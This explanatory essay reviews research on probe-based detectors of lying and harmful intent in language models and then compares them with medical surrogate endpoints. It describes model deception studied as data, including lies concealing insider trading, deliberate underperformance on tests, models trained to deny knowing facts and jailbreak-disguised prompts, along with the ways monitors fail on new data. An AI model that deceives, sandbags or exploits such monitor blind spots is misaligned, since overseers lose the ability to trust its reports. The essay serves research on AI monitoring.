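Huang and colleagues' causal features had this problem less, probably because each one held a single value that the task required, such as whether a price was above a limit. The heads that Opiełka and colleagues identified as causal also influence the language and form of the reply. An intervention can show that some activations affect the output, but the output includes much besides the behaviour a monitor is meant to detect. Developers can check a feature for this problem before choosing it by comparing its activations on the same behaviour in several formats. They need labelled examples in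 each format, but they don't need to steer the model.

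## Does being able to say what a detector reads make it more reliable?

A developer who can describe the features a detector reads can remove the ones that look like accidents of the training data. If a lie detector relies on a feature for question marks, the developer can see the problem without running a causal experiment. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to make this practical, because many of their features can be described in words. Several teams have tested whether detectors built from such features work better on new data. Mostly they don't, with some exceptions, including one in deception detection.

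### SAE probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a tweet is happy. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text. An SAE probe uses sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead of the plain activations. To build one, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them.

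The researchers expected SAE probes to have an advantage when training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features has less opportunity to fit noise. To test this, they chose whichever of several kinds of probe did best on validation data, with and without SAE probes among the options. Including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance when data were plentiful and balanced, and made no meaningful difference when data were scarce or unbalanced. Validation scores are unreliable when data are mislabelled, so in that case they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better on average.

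Eight of the tasks also had a shifted test set. The researchers translated the text for three of them, and for another three they altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The other two used existing sets of unusually hard examples. On these tests, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the plain activations.

Weak baselines can easily make SAE probes look better than they are. Letting SAE probes use every token of a text raised the share of 60 tasks on which they beat ordinary last-token probes from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token. Kantamneni and Engels write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

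### What a description leaves out

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to repair SAE probes using descriptions. For each of three shifted tasks on which the probes had done badly, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe eight of the features that best separated the classes. OpenAI's o1 then ranked the features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, with instructions to rank a feature low if it looked spurious given the coming shift. The researchers dropped features from the bottom of the ranking until only one was left.

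This pruning raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for recognising sentences that contain the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about logical entailment. For the remaining task, telling whether a historical figure was a politician, the researchers report an increase of 0.077 in the main text. However, they conclude from this result that the task needs all eight features, and they write in the appendix that pruning failed there, so the change was probably a decrease. Both improvements were small compared with the loss caused by the shift.

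The "living room" task shows why. Its best feature had a description that fitted the task perfectly, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". The feature's AUROC was 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. When the researchers had GPT-4o translate the phrase "living room" alone into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

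The description accurately summarised the texts that activated the feature, but it didn't mention that the feature depended on English. Such descriptions omit texts that *should* activate a feature but don't, so they are better evidence about a detector's false alarms than about its misses. A developer could have found the gap by translating one phrase, without labelled French data, but only if they had thought to try another language.

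Descriptions can also be wrong about what activates a feature. One of the eight "living room" features was described as responding to laboratory equipment, and o1 ranked it last, but it had the highest AUROC on the French sentences, 0.648. The researchers suspect either a poor description or some quirk of the test set. The ranking was still somewhat informative, since the top four features averaged 0.59 in French and the bottom four 0.52. In another task, pruning by description would have removed a feature described as "names of researchers and scientific authors", which detected Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989.

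The same thing could happen with deception. In the lying game in *The Secret Agenda*, most of the deception features stayed inactive, and the only expected feature that was reliably active was labelled "secrecy in interactions". A developer searching for lies might well have ranked it below a feature labelled "deception and betrayal".

### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

In a 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe their main test of the team's prediction that SAE probes would transfer better. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose, including when a jailbreak disguised it. The training prompts used four jailbreaks, such as role-play instructions, while the shifted test set used two others and drew its prompts from different sources. To make the task harder, the team also turned some alarming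 prompts into innocent ones, for example by asking the model only to count the words in them. The shifted set used different harmless requests, such as repeating the text in capitals.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the shifted set. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Around 20 features fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they did worse than the ordinary probe on the shifted set. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

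Part of the problem is that an SAE loses information. The researchers trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations and compared it with a probe trained on the originals. Using the reconstructions lowered AUROC by 0.002 on ordinary test data but by 0.048 on the shifted set. A developer who looked only at ordinary test data would therefore have thought the lost information was unimportant.

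Nobody knows a language model's true features, so it's hard to tell whether an SAE has failed to find them. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) instead uses artificial activations built from known features. Ordinary probes detected those features with an average F1 score (which combines the share of cases caught and the share of flags that are correct) of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. So vague concepts and noisy labels in language model experiments don't fully explain the gap between SAE probes and ordinary ones.

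Better SAEs might close that gap, but Smith and colleagues point out that even those may represent a spurious cue as cleanly as the real one. In an early version of their data, one of the best features for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones was apparently a feature for question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions. If harmful intent and punctuation both predict the label, training a probe on a handful of features does not favour intent over punctuation.

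The feature's description did help here, because it led the researchers to the fault in the data. They then gave the two sets the same formatting before training the probes they compared. The ordinary probe's 0.999 may therefore be partly due to SAEs, even though it doesn't use any SAE features.

This kind of inspection can be done without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found that their best SAE feature for recognising AI-written text was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In the dataset, AI-written texts usually ended with a full stop and human ones with a space. The researchers could have learned the same thing by running an ordinary probe over millions of tokens of unrelated text, because the tokens it scored highest were also punctuation. SAEs do have the advantage of separating cues that an ordinary probe mixes into one score. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position*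 that SAEs may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already have in mind but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones.

### When the right feature exists but the search misses it

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, searched Gemma 2's SAE features for ones that indicate whether a question can be answered from a short passage, using 2,000 examples. The best single features were about 80% accurate on such questions, and ordinary probes about 90%.

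They then applied both to other forms of the task, such as equations with an undefined variable and questions about the age of a celebrity or an unknown person. Some features matched the ordinary probe on a similar set of passages, and some did fairly well on the celebrity questions, where the ordinary probe did badly, but the features transferred poorly to yes/no questions about passages. Combining several features improved accuracy on the original questions, but on new ones the combination did no better than the best single feature.

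When the researchers searched each new dataset directly, they found good features for the yes/no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but these differed from the features that had looked best on the original passages. A developer without labelled data from the new setting would not have known to choose them.

New combinations of familiar concepts can also cause errors. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes some of these errors to models having more concepts than activations, so that concepts must share activations. Suppose a model stores three concepts in two activations. Concept A adds (1, 0), B adds (0, 1) and C adds (−0.8, −0.6). In the training texts, A and C each appear with B but never with each other, so a probe that reports A whenever the first activation is positive is always right on those texts. But if a new text contains A at strength 0.5 and C at strength 1,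 the activations are (−0.3, −0.6) and the probe misses A.

In principle, a method that identifies which concepts are present could still find A, since no other pair of these concepts produces those activations. SAEs are supposed to do this, but the paper reports that current ones also fail on new combinations. It proposes better methods for recovering the concepts rather than a return to linear probes.

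### From synthetic to real data

The best evidence in favour of SAE probes comes from a commercial detector for personal information, such as names and addresses, in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the detector, which Rakuten developed with the interpretability company Goodfire. They couldn't train on customers' real data, so they trained it entirely on messages written by language models and tested it on real ones. The real messages varied more in length and format and contained a different mix of personal information.

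SAE probes, which Rakuten deployed, held up considerably better under this shift than probes on plain activations, including those that learn which tokens to attend to. A small language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes when a prediction had to cover exactly the right words, and did better when covering half of those words was enough.

Goodfire was surprised by the result and offers several possible reasons. The shift may have been larger than in earlier studies, and the SAE had fewer features relative to the activations it read, which may have stopped it from splitting one concept into many. The detector also had to judge every token instead of whole prompts, and many messages were in Japanese, which the underlying model, Llama 3.1 8B, handles less well than English. A separate comparison on synthetic data gives some support to the last reason, since SAE probes beat the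 others in Japanese and mixed-language text but not in English alone.

Goodfire develops and sells interpretability tools, so an independent replication would be valuable. The company found the features easy to interpret, but it doesn't report that anyone chose or rejected features based on their descriptions. The SAE may have helped only by supplying inputs from which a classifier could learn more reliably. If so, the same probe would have done as well even if nobody had been able to say what the features represented.

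### Choosing features by their descriptions

An experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gave good reason to hope for more from descriptions. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. On a balanced test set, the classifier identified the profession correctly only 61.9% of the time.

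The researchers then applied a method they call SHIFT. They found the 67 SAE features that contributed most to the classifier's decisions and read examples of text on which each was active. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, such as those that promote female-associated words, and set them to zero. Accuracy on the balanced set rose to 88.5%. After further training on the original biased data, accuracy reached 93.1%, about the same as that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

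SHIFT required no biographies of male nurses or female professors. Deleting the features that people chose by judgement gave 88.5% accuracy, the same as using labelled balanced data to choose which 55 features to delete. The researchers could not choose individual neurons by judgement, because almost none had a recognisable meaning.

The experiment used a very small model, Pythia-70M, and a cue that was unusually easy to name. Results on larger models were mixed. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the test on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Without further training, SHIFT raised accuracy only from 69.6% to 72.8% on the smaller model and from 70.8% to 77.1% on the larger one, while linear probing reached 90.5% and 95.0%. SHIFT had removed nearly all the information about gender, so accuracy presumably stayed low because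 the deleted features also carried information about the profession. Further training brought the smaller model above 90%.

The most encouraging result for deception comes from Yoo and Skapars's *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They found that a few directions in the training data carry over to new kinds of deception, but they identified those directions with a search that used labelled examples from the new datasets. They also tried to find such directions from descriptions alone.

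The researchers trained on role-played deception by Llama-3.1-8B and divided the activations into principal components, the directions along which the training data vary most. For each of the top 100 components, a language model read the eight training examples with the highest scores and the eight with the lowest, and described the contrast. A language model judge then rated from 1 to 10 how likely it was to carry over to other kinds of deception. The highest rating was 6, and the researchers trained a probe on only the 19 components that received it in two separate runs.

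| Test data | Ordinary probe | Components chosen by description | Components chosen with labelled test-domain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that conceal insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberate underperformance on tests | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The descriptions therefore closed 78% of the gap on insider trading and 25% on underperformance. A third dataset was uninformative because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on it.

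The descriptions of the components seem to have supplied information that the training labels could not. Having only 19 inputs gives a probe less room to overfit, but that alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because a probe on the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both datasets. A probe on the 81 components the judge had not selected also did much worse, and ranking components by how heavily the original probe relied on them didn't help either. Yoo and Skapars think the original probe relied on surface features of the role-plays, while the components that transferred expressed the same contrast more abstractly.

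The judge looked for general contrasts among 100 directions, whereas o1, in the living-room experiment, could only rank eight features that had already been selected for separating the training classes. If none of those eight worked in French, no ranking could have helped. This difference may explain why descriptions worked so much better here, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

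The result also comes from only one model and one training dataset. Yoo and Skapars did not test whether altering the selected components affects lying, so their descriptions of what the components represent are hypotheses. The method helped less as the new data differed more from the training data. A detector that scores 0.662 is also of little use for monitoring.

### Detectors designed from a theory of lying

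Researchers can also build a new direction from an idea about what lying involves, without collecting labelled lies. One idea is that a model lies by playing a character who would lie. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had two small Llama models play deceptive and honest characters and compared their activations. The resulting "persona directions" worked fairly well as detectors on several unseen datasets, and probes limited to the main persona directions transferred better than probes on all the activations.

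Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt this detector for Llama-3.3-70B. They computed the persona direction by taking the average activation for deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and subtracting the average for honest ones, such as a fact checker and a whistleblower. The detector scored only 0.593 at the model's middle layer, and 0.148 at an earlier layer, on the false denials of hazardous knowledge from Liars' Bench.

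The researchers' explanation was that the deceptive characters lied by controlling what they disclosed, whereas nearly all the lies in this dataset were claims not to know something. The researchers therefore added four characters who know the answer and deny it, such as an "amnesiac witness" and a "feigned novice", along with six honest counterparts. The widened direction scored 0.912. The mechanistic account seems to have helped as it should, by explaining a failure and suggesting a repair that worked.

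### Holding the words fixed

The repair worked mostly because the widened direction responded to the wording of a denial. To test for this, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Llama gave 78 lies and 112 honest replies with this wording, so a detector couldn't separate them by phrasing. On these replies, the widened direction's AUROC fell from 0.912 to 0.721.

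The problem is clearer with a direction built from the ten new characters alone. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, this detector flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials, and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. It therefore behaved almost exactly like the rule, described earlier, that only checks whether a reply denies knowledge. Its overall results still looked very good because only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were denials, so it classified roughly 94% of honest answers correctly.

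Steering would not have exposed this fault, because pushing Llama along the widened direction did make it conceal unwelcome facts more often.

### Comparison with random directions

The persona direction's AUROC of 0.721 on Llama's identical sentences is above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but some random directions score as high. The researchers scored the same replies along 1,000 random directions, took the range containing the middle 95% of those AUROCs, and counted a detector as successful only if it scored above that range. The top of the range was 0.733, so the persona direction did not count as successful.

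If the lies and the honest replies had the same distribution of activations, about 97.5% of random directions should score below 0.58 or so with this many replies. The random directions scored much higher because the two groups differ in other ways. The sentences are identical, but they answer different questions, and the model's activations while it writes a reply still reflect the question. On the full dataset, where the wording also differs, the top of the range for random directions at the middle layer was 0.926, so even the widened direction's 0.912 fell within that range.

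This control doesn't show whether the choice of characters mattered, so Al Zami and colleagues also built directions from random characters. They drew 35 from a published list of 274, divided them into groups of the same sizes as the original ones, and repeated the division 99 times. Contrasting the original deceptive and honest characters did help. Across several kinds of lie, the widened direction averaged 0.916, compared with 0.828 at the top of the range for random characters.

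The evidence for the ten characters added to repair the false denials is much weaker. They raised the average over five datasets by 0.101, but about one in six random additions to a random set of characters raised it by as much. Without the false denials, the persona direction that transferred best contrasted flatterers and yes-men with critics and sceptics. It scored 0.936, against 0.917 for the widened direction, although none of its characters was chosen for being deceptive. This is some evidence against the idea that these directions work because they represent lying.

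### The knowledge direction

The fixed-wording test suits the knowledge direction described earlier, which contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can. The table gives AUROCs on replies with the same wording, except for Gemma, where the researchers could match only the opening sentence.

| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Top of the random range |
|---|---|---|---|
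| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The Gemma result is the least certain because the test included only 34 lies. On Mistral, a persona direction also beat the random range, so the finding that persona directions track only wording does not hold for every model.

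Even the good results may not show that the direction tracks whether the model knows the answer. The lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so the direction might respond to something about the questions, such as their topic. The control for wording can't rule this out. Ruling it out would require two models that differ only in whether they know the answer, both giving the same denial to the same question.

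Al Zami and colleagues came close to this with versions of Llama and Mistral that other researchers had trained to know a user's gender and deny knowing it. The original model lacks this training, so it can serve as a control by processing the same transcripts. On Llama, the knowledge direction scored 0.861 in the trained model, slightly above the random range, and 0.629 in the original. On Mistral, it scored 0.440 in the trained model, worse than guessing.

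The theory also did not clearly produce a better detector than ordinary training. On Llama's identical sentences, a probe fitted in the standard way to honest and deceptive instructions scored 0.779, statistically indistinguishable from the knowledge direction's 0.793. On Mistral, the knowledge direction was ahead by 0.073. The knowledge direction was less dependable outside the fixed-wording tests. On Llama's full set of false denials, it scored 0.865, but only 0.349 after the researchers removed the part of the direction that tracks the wording of a denial. On a separate set of Gemma's lies, it usually ranked honest answers above lies, with an AUROC of 0.236.

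The researchers also fixed their method in advance and tested it on data from an outside lie-detection competition, with models they had not used to design it. The sum of the widened persona direction and the knowledge direction averaged 0.657 over the eight datasets they could use, which would have placed it 16th among 30 entries. The persona direction alone averaged 0.705 (11th), and the standard probe averaged 0.784 (fifth). Including the models' written reasoning in the activations raised the combined detector to 0.758 and the persona direction to 0.799. The winning method among those with access to activations had the suspect model judge its own transcript.

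## What does medicine require before one measurement can stand in for another?

Most of the experiments described so far measured how well a detector recognises lies or mistakes in new cases. Medicine sets a harder test for surrogate endpoints, the stand-in measurements that researchers use to judge whether a treatment worked. Between 17% and 78% of trials use one as their primary outcome, depending on the disease and the definition, according to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024). A surrogate can shorten a trial by years, but it can also lead regulators to approve a drug that does nothing for patients or harms them.

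### Prentice's four conditions

Most later work starts from the definition that Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed. Let Z be the treatment (1 for patients who get the drug, 0 for those who don't), S the surrogate and T the true endpoint. S is a surrogate for T if a valid test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects T:

P(S | Z) = P(S) if and only if P(T | Z) = P(T)

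Checking this directly would take many trials, so Prentice looked for conditions that researchers could check with data from one. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set them out as four:

1. P(S | Z) ≠ P(S). The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. P(T | Z) ≠ P(T). The treatment affects the true endpoint.
3. P(T | S) ≠ P(T). The surrogate predicts the true endpoint.
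4. P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S). Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the true endpoint.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, because it requires any effect of the treatment on T to go through S. Prentice's main example is a trial of breast cancer screening that counts advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out rarely kill, since screening might otherwise prevent deaths from them. It also has to be strict enough that once a woman has an advanced cancer, earlier screening no longer affects her chance of dying from it. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

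A measurement also counts as a surrogate only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs, which work through a different mechanism.

If S has only two values, the four conditions are enough to satisfy the definition. With more values, a treatment can change S in ways whose effects on T cancel out. In an artificial example from Buyse and Molenberghs, S has three levels, at which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients have the bad outcome. The treatment moves 40% of all patients out of the middle level, half to the better level and half to the worse. The treatment changes S, S predicts T, and the treatment makes no further difference once S is known. But 56% of patients have the bad outcome with or without the treatment, so researchers who measured only S would wrongly conclude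 that the treatment affects T. Prentice assumed that such cases don't occur and noted that researchers would have to justify the assumption.

### A surrogate that improves while patients die

Suppose a drug reduces the share of heart patients with an irregular heartbeat (arrhythmia) from 60% to 20%. These are the results of a trial that also counted deaths:

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
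| Patients with arrhythmia | 60% | 20% |
| Deaths among patients with arrhythmia | 10% | 14% |
| Deaths among patients without arrhythmia | 4% | 8% |
| Deaths among all patients | 7.6% | 9.2% |

The last row follows from the others:

- untreated: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 4% = 7.6%
- treated: 0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 8% = 9.2%

The first three conditions hold. The drug affects arrhythmia, it affects deaths, and patients with arrhythmia die more often in both the treated and untreated groups. The fourth fails, because treated patients die more often than untreated patients with the same heart rhythm.

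Taken at face value, the drug suppresses arrhythmia, which alone would lower the overall death rate to 5.2% if the death rates with and without arrhythmia stayed at 10% and 4%. But it also adds four percentage points to everyone's risk of death by some other route, which more than cancels the gain of 2.4 points. In a trial that measured only arrhythmia, the drug would have looked like a great success. The numbers are invented, but real antiarrhythmic drugs followed the same pattern.

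A treatment can improve a surrogate, and a better surrogate can go with a better outcome, yet the treatment can still make the outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* and showed that several formal definitions of a surrogate then in use did not rule it out.

A failure of the fourth condition doesn't always produce the paradox. If the drug in the example added only one point to everyone's risk, deaths would still fall, from 7.6% to 6.2%. To avoid being misled about the direction of an effect, researchers can therefore make do with less than Prentice asked for. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox, for a surrogate and an outcome where higher is better:

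- Within each treatment group, patients with higher values of S tend to have better outcomes, over the whole range of S.
- The treatment shifts S upwards over its whole range, so that it doesn't raise some values at the cost of lowering others.
- At every value of S, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

The third condition is a weaker form of Prentice's fourth. It allows the treatment to have extra benefits but no extra harms, so the arrhythmia drug fails it.

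Researchers can check these conditions only where they have measured the true endpoint, but they want a surrogate for trials where they haven't. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) describes the usual situation. A finished study measured both the surrogate and the true endpoint, a new study measured only the surrogate, and the paradox might occur in the new study although it didn't in the finished one. Statisticians can estimate that risk, but *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) notes that existing methods rely on strong assumptions, such as normally distributed data and linear relationships.

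The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele suggested relying on background knowledge instead. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015) summarise his three questions in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*. He asks whether the treatment might harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate, whether the surrogate and the outcome might be associated only because they share a cause, and whether the treatment might change the surrogate in one set of people while the surrogate matters for the outcome in another. An example of the third problem is a drug that suppresses only harmless arrhythmias, which would improve the surrogate without preventing any deaths. If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", the surrogate is more trustworthy. This is a judgement about mechanisms, and MacCormick and colleagues accept that it is subjective.

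### Why the fourth condition is hard to establish

A trial can show that the first three conditions hold, because each requires a difference to exist. The fourth is harder to show because it requires that there be no difference, and a trial that finds none may have been too small to detect one.

Buyse and Molenberghs demonstrate this with a trial of interferon for age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys vision. They asked whether losing two lines on an eye chart by six months could stand in for losing three lines by one year. The drug turned out to be harmful, with 54% of patients on interferon losing three lines by one year, compared with 38% on placebo. The gap was similar at six months, when 54% of patients on interferon and 37% on placebo had lost two lines. Early loss also predicted later loss well, since 80% of patients with the early loss went on to have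 the later one, compared with 17% of the others. The first three conditions therefore held.

Buyse and Molenberghs checked the fourth by comparing patients with the same early result. The remaining difference between interferon and placebo was not statistically significant (p = 0.34), so the early loss passed. But the trial had only 190 patients. Among those without an early loss, 9 of the 40 on interferon (22.5%) and 9 of the 65 on placebo (14%) went on to lose three lines. This difference might be due to chance or to a substantial harm that the six-month test misses.

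One response is to estimate how much of the treatment's effect on T disappears after adjusting for S, instead of testing whether all of it does. In the eye trial the estimate was 45%, with a 95% confidence interval from −30% to 435%. With ten times as many patients and the same pattern of results, the interval would have been 22% to 75%, and the early loss would have counted as an incomplete surrogate. Researchers can estimate this proportion reasonably well only when the treatment's effect on T is more than about four times its standard error, and by then they already know that the treatment affects T and hardly need a surrogate for it.

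MacCormick and colleagues conclude that Prentice's criteria can reject a poor surrogate but never validate a good one. They add that the criteria do not account for hidden common causes of S and T. Studying more patients would not solve this second problem, as another invented example shows.

Suppose half of all patients have weak hearts, and nobody has measured which half. A weak heart makes both arrhythmia and death more likely, but arrhythmia itself doesn't cause death. A new drug suppresses arrhythmia. By a separate route, it also lowers everyone's risk of death by two percentage points, from 13% to 11% for patients with weak hearts and from 3% to 1% for the rest.

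| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with arrhythmia | 60% | 20% |
| Share of these with weak hearts | 70% | 90% |
| Deaths among them | 10% | 10% |
| Patients without arrhythmia | 40% | 80% |
| Share of these with weak hearts | 20% | 40% |
| Deaths among them | 5% | 5% |
| Deaths among all patients | 8% | 6% |

All four conditions hold exactly, so a researcher who couldn't see the weak hearts would conclude that the drug saves lives by suppressing arrhythmia. But the fourth condition holds only because the treated patients' frailty cancels out the drug's separate benefit. Patients who still have arrhythmia despite the drug are especially frail. Treated patients without arrhythmia are also frail, though less so, because many of them would have had arrhythmia without the drug. If a second drug suppressed arrhythmia equally well but lacked the separate benefit, deaths would stay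 at 8%, although the "validated" surrogate would predict 6%.

### From patients to trials

A trial of the second drug would have exposed the mistake. Researchers have largely replaced Prentice's criteria with an approach based on this idea. They collect many trials and check whether effects on the surrogate have predicted effects on the true endpoint.

Buyse and Molenberghs took a step towards it by separating two questions that the fourth condition combines. The first is whether, among people on the same treatment, those with a worse S also have a worse T. The second is how large the treatment's effect on T is compared with its effect on S. In the eye trial, the answer to the first was clearly yes, since the odds of a later loss were about 19 times as high for patients with an early loss (confidence interval 9 to 39). For the second, the two estimated effects were almost equal, with a ratio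 of 0.94, but the interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15. One trial contains many patients but only one comparison of treatments, so it provides far more evidence on the first question than on the second.

Each of several trials gives two numbers, the effect on S and the effect on T. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in the effects on T that a straight line based on the effects on S accounts for. Suppose four drugs cut arrhythmia by 10, 20, 30 and 40 percentage points. The R² is 1 if they cut deaths by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points respectively, and 0 if they cut deaths by 1, 3, 3 and 1 points. In the second case, all four drugs save lives, but a bigger effect on arrhythmia doesn't indicate a bigger effect on deaths.

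Two examples from breast cancer show how far the patient level and the trial level can diverge. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, compare them:

| | Complete response | Disease-free survival |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | No cancer left in the breast tissue that surgeons remove after drug treatment | Time until the cancer returns or the patient dies |
| What it stands in for | Survival without relapse or similar events | Overall survival |
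| Evidence | 12 trials, 11,955 patients | 8 trials, 21,480 patients |
| Patient-level association | Event rate 56% lower in patients with a complete response | Correlation of 0.90 |
| Trial-level R² | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |

A woman whose breast tumour has disappeared by the time of surgery has a much better outlook than one whose tumour has not. But knowing that a new drug makes more tumours disappear barely helps predict how much it will reduce relapses. A drug's effect on disease-free survival does match its effect on overall survival, once one outlying trial is excluded, and using disease-free survival could roughly halve the time needed to analyse a trial. A doctor advising a patient can rely on either tumour disappearance or disease-free survival, but a company testing a drug against HER2-positive breast cancer, the type covered by the disease-free survival analysis,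 has good evidence only for disease-free survival.

Researchers can test a trial-level relationship much as probes are tested on datasets left out of training. In *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015) hide each trial's effect on T in turn, predict it from that trial's effect on S and the data from the other trials, and check whether the hidden figure falls within the predicted range.

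None of this requires S to cause T. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, distinguish two traditions. In one, often used in vaccine development, researchers predict the treatment's effect on T from its effect on S and knowledge of how S affects T. In the other, common in cancer research, they predict it from how effects on S and T have correlated across past trials. Buyse and colleagues, who work in the second tradition, say that a high trial-level correlation is useful for prediction but doesn't show that S lies on the causal path.

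Principal stratification, which Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced in 2002, lets researchers ask the causal question without assuming that patients with the same S are comparable, an assumption the example of the weak hearts showed to be unsafe. Each patient has two potential values of S, one with the treatment and one without. As *Hard, harder, hardest* explains, researchers compare the treatment's effect on T in two groups, patients whose S the treatment would change and patients whose S it would not. If S is a good surrogate, the treatment should have little or no effect on T in the second group. The groups don't depend on who received the treatment, so comparing treated and untreated patients within each group is as fair as the randomisation.

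Nobody can observe both potential values, with and without the drug, for the same patient. A fall in arrhythmia from 60% to 20% might mean that the drug prevents it in 40% of patients and causes it in none, or that the drug prevents it in 60% and causes it in another 20%. The drug leaves rhythm unchanged in 60% of patients in the first case and 20% in the second, but a trial of any size would give the same results for arrhythmia in both. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, deal with this by assuming the worst case that the data allow. Their measure of a surrogate's value therefore shrinks towards zero if the surrogate might improve in the same patients whose outcomes get worse.

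### Does a failed surrogate need a biological explanation?

When a surrogate predicts well for patients but poorly across trials, researchers are tempted to look for a biological reason. For complete response in breast cancer, a common suggestion is that some drugs act differently on the tumour in the breast than on cancer that has already spread. Buyse and colleagues consider such explanations "speculative as well as unnecessary", because three general causes are enough to produce the gap:

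- *The treatment affects survival directly.* If a drug's lethal side effects increase in step with its effect on the tumour, patients may gain nothing from better tumour response.
- *Other factors affect both measurements.* Patients with less aggressive disease tend to do well on both the surrogate and survival. This creates a strong association between patients even if the treatment's effects on the two are unrelated.
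- *Doctors act on the surrogate.* If a tumour has not disappeared by the time of surgery, the doctor may prescribe stronger drugs afterwards. Suppose drug A clears more tumours than drug B, but the stronger drugs make up the difference for everyone else. Survival will then be the same on A and B, even if clearing the tumour really does prolong life.

Buyse and colleagues think the third may be the most important. Better follow-up treatment may also have weakened a surrogate that once worked well. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progressed had a trial-level R² of 0.98 for survival in 10 trials from a period when patients had only one family of drugs for follow-up treatment. In a more recent analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46.

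The argument is a good reason not to invent an explanation for a disappointing result. An R² of 0.03 doesn't show that complete response lacks biological importance, and we can't tell from these data which cause was responsible. But the causes would call for different remedies. If doctors' later decisions weakened the link, a trial that gave everyone the same follow-up treatment might restore it, but such a trial wouldn't help if the cause was the drug's toxicity.

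A biological account also helps researchers decide which past trials are relevant. Buyse and colleagues warn, as Buyse and Molenberghs had in 1998, that a relationship found with older drugs may not hold for a drug with a new mechanism of action. The R² summarises how well the surrogate worked for treatments already tested, but someone must still judge whether the next treatment is similar enough. Prentice thought arguing that a surrogate met his conditions would usually require mechanistic considerations as well as data. He was nonetheless "somewhat pessimistic", citing a large prevention trial in which lower blood pressure, less smoking and lower cholesterol had not produced the expected fall in deaths from heart disease.

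### When the surrogate makes the decisions

Software companies now face the same problem with products built on language models. Before releasing a change, such as a new prompt, a team can score the product's answers on a set of test tasks, often using another language model as the judge. It can also run an A/B test, which gives the change to a random share of users and measures the effect. Scoring is much quicker, so teams want to know when they can skip the A/B test. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone* (Schultzberg, 2026) treats the test score as the surrogate, the result for users as the true endpoint, and each change to the product as a trial.

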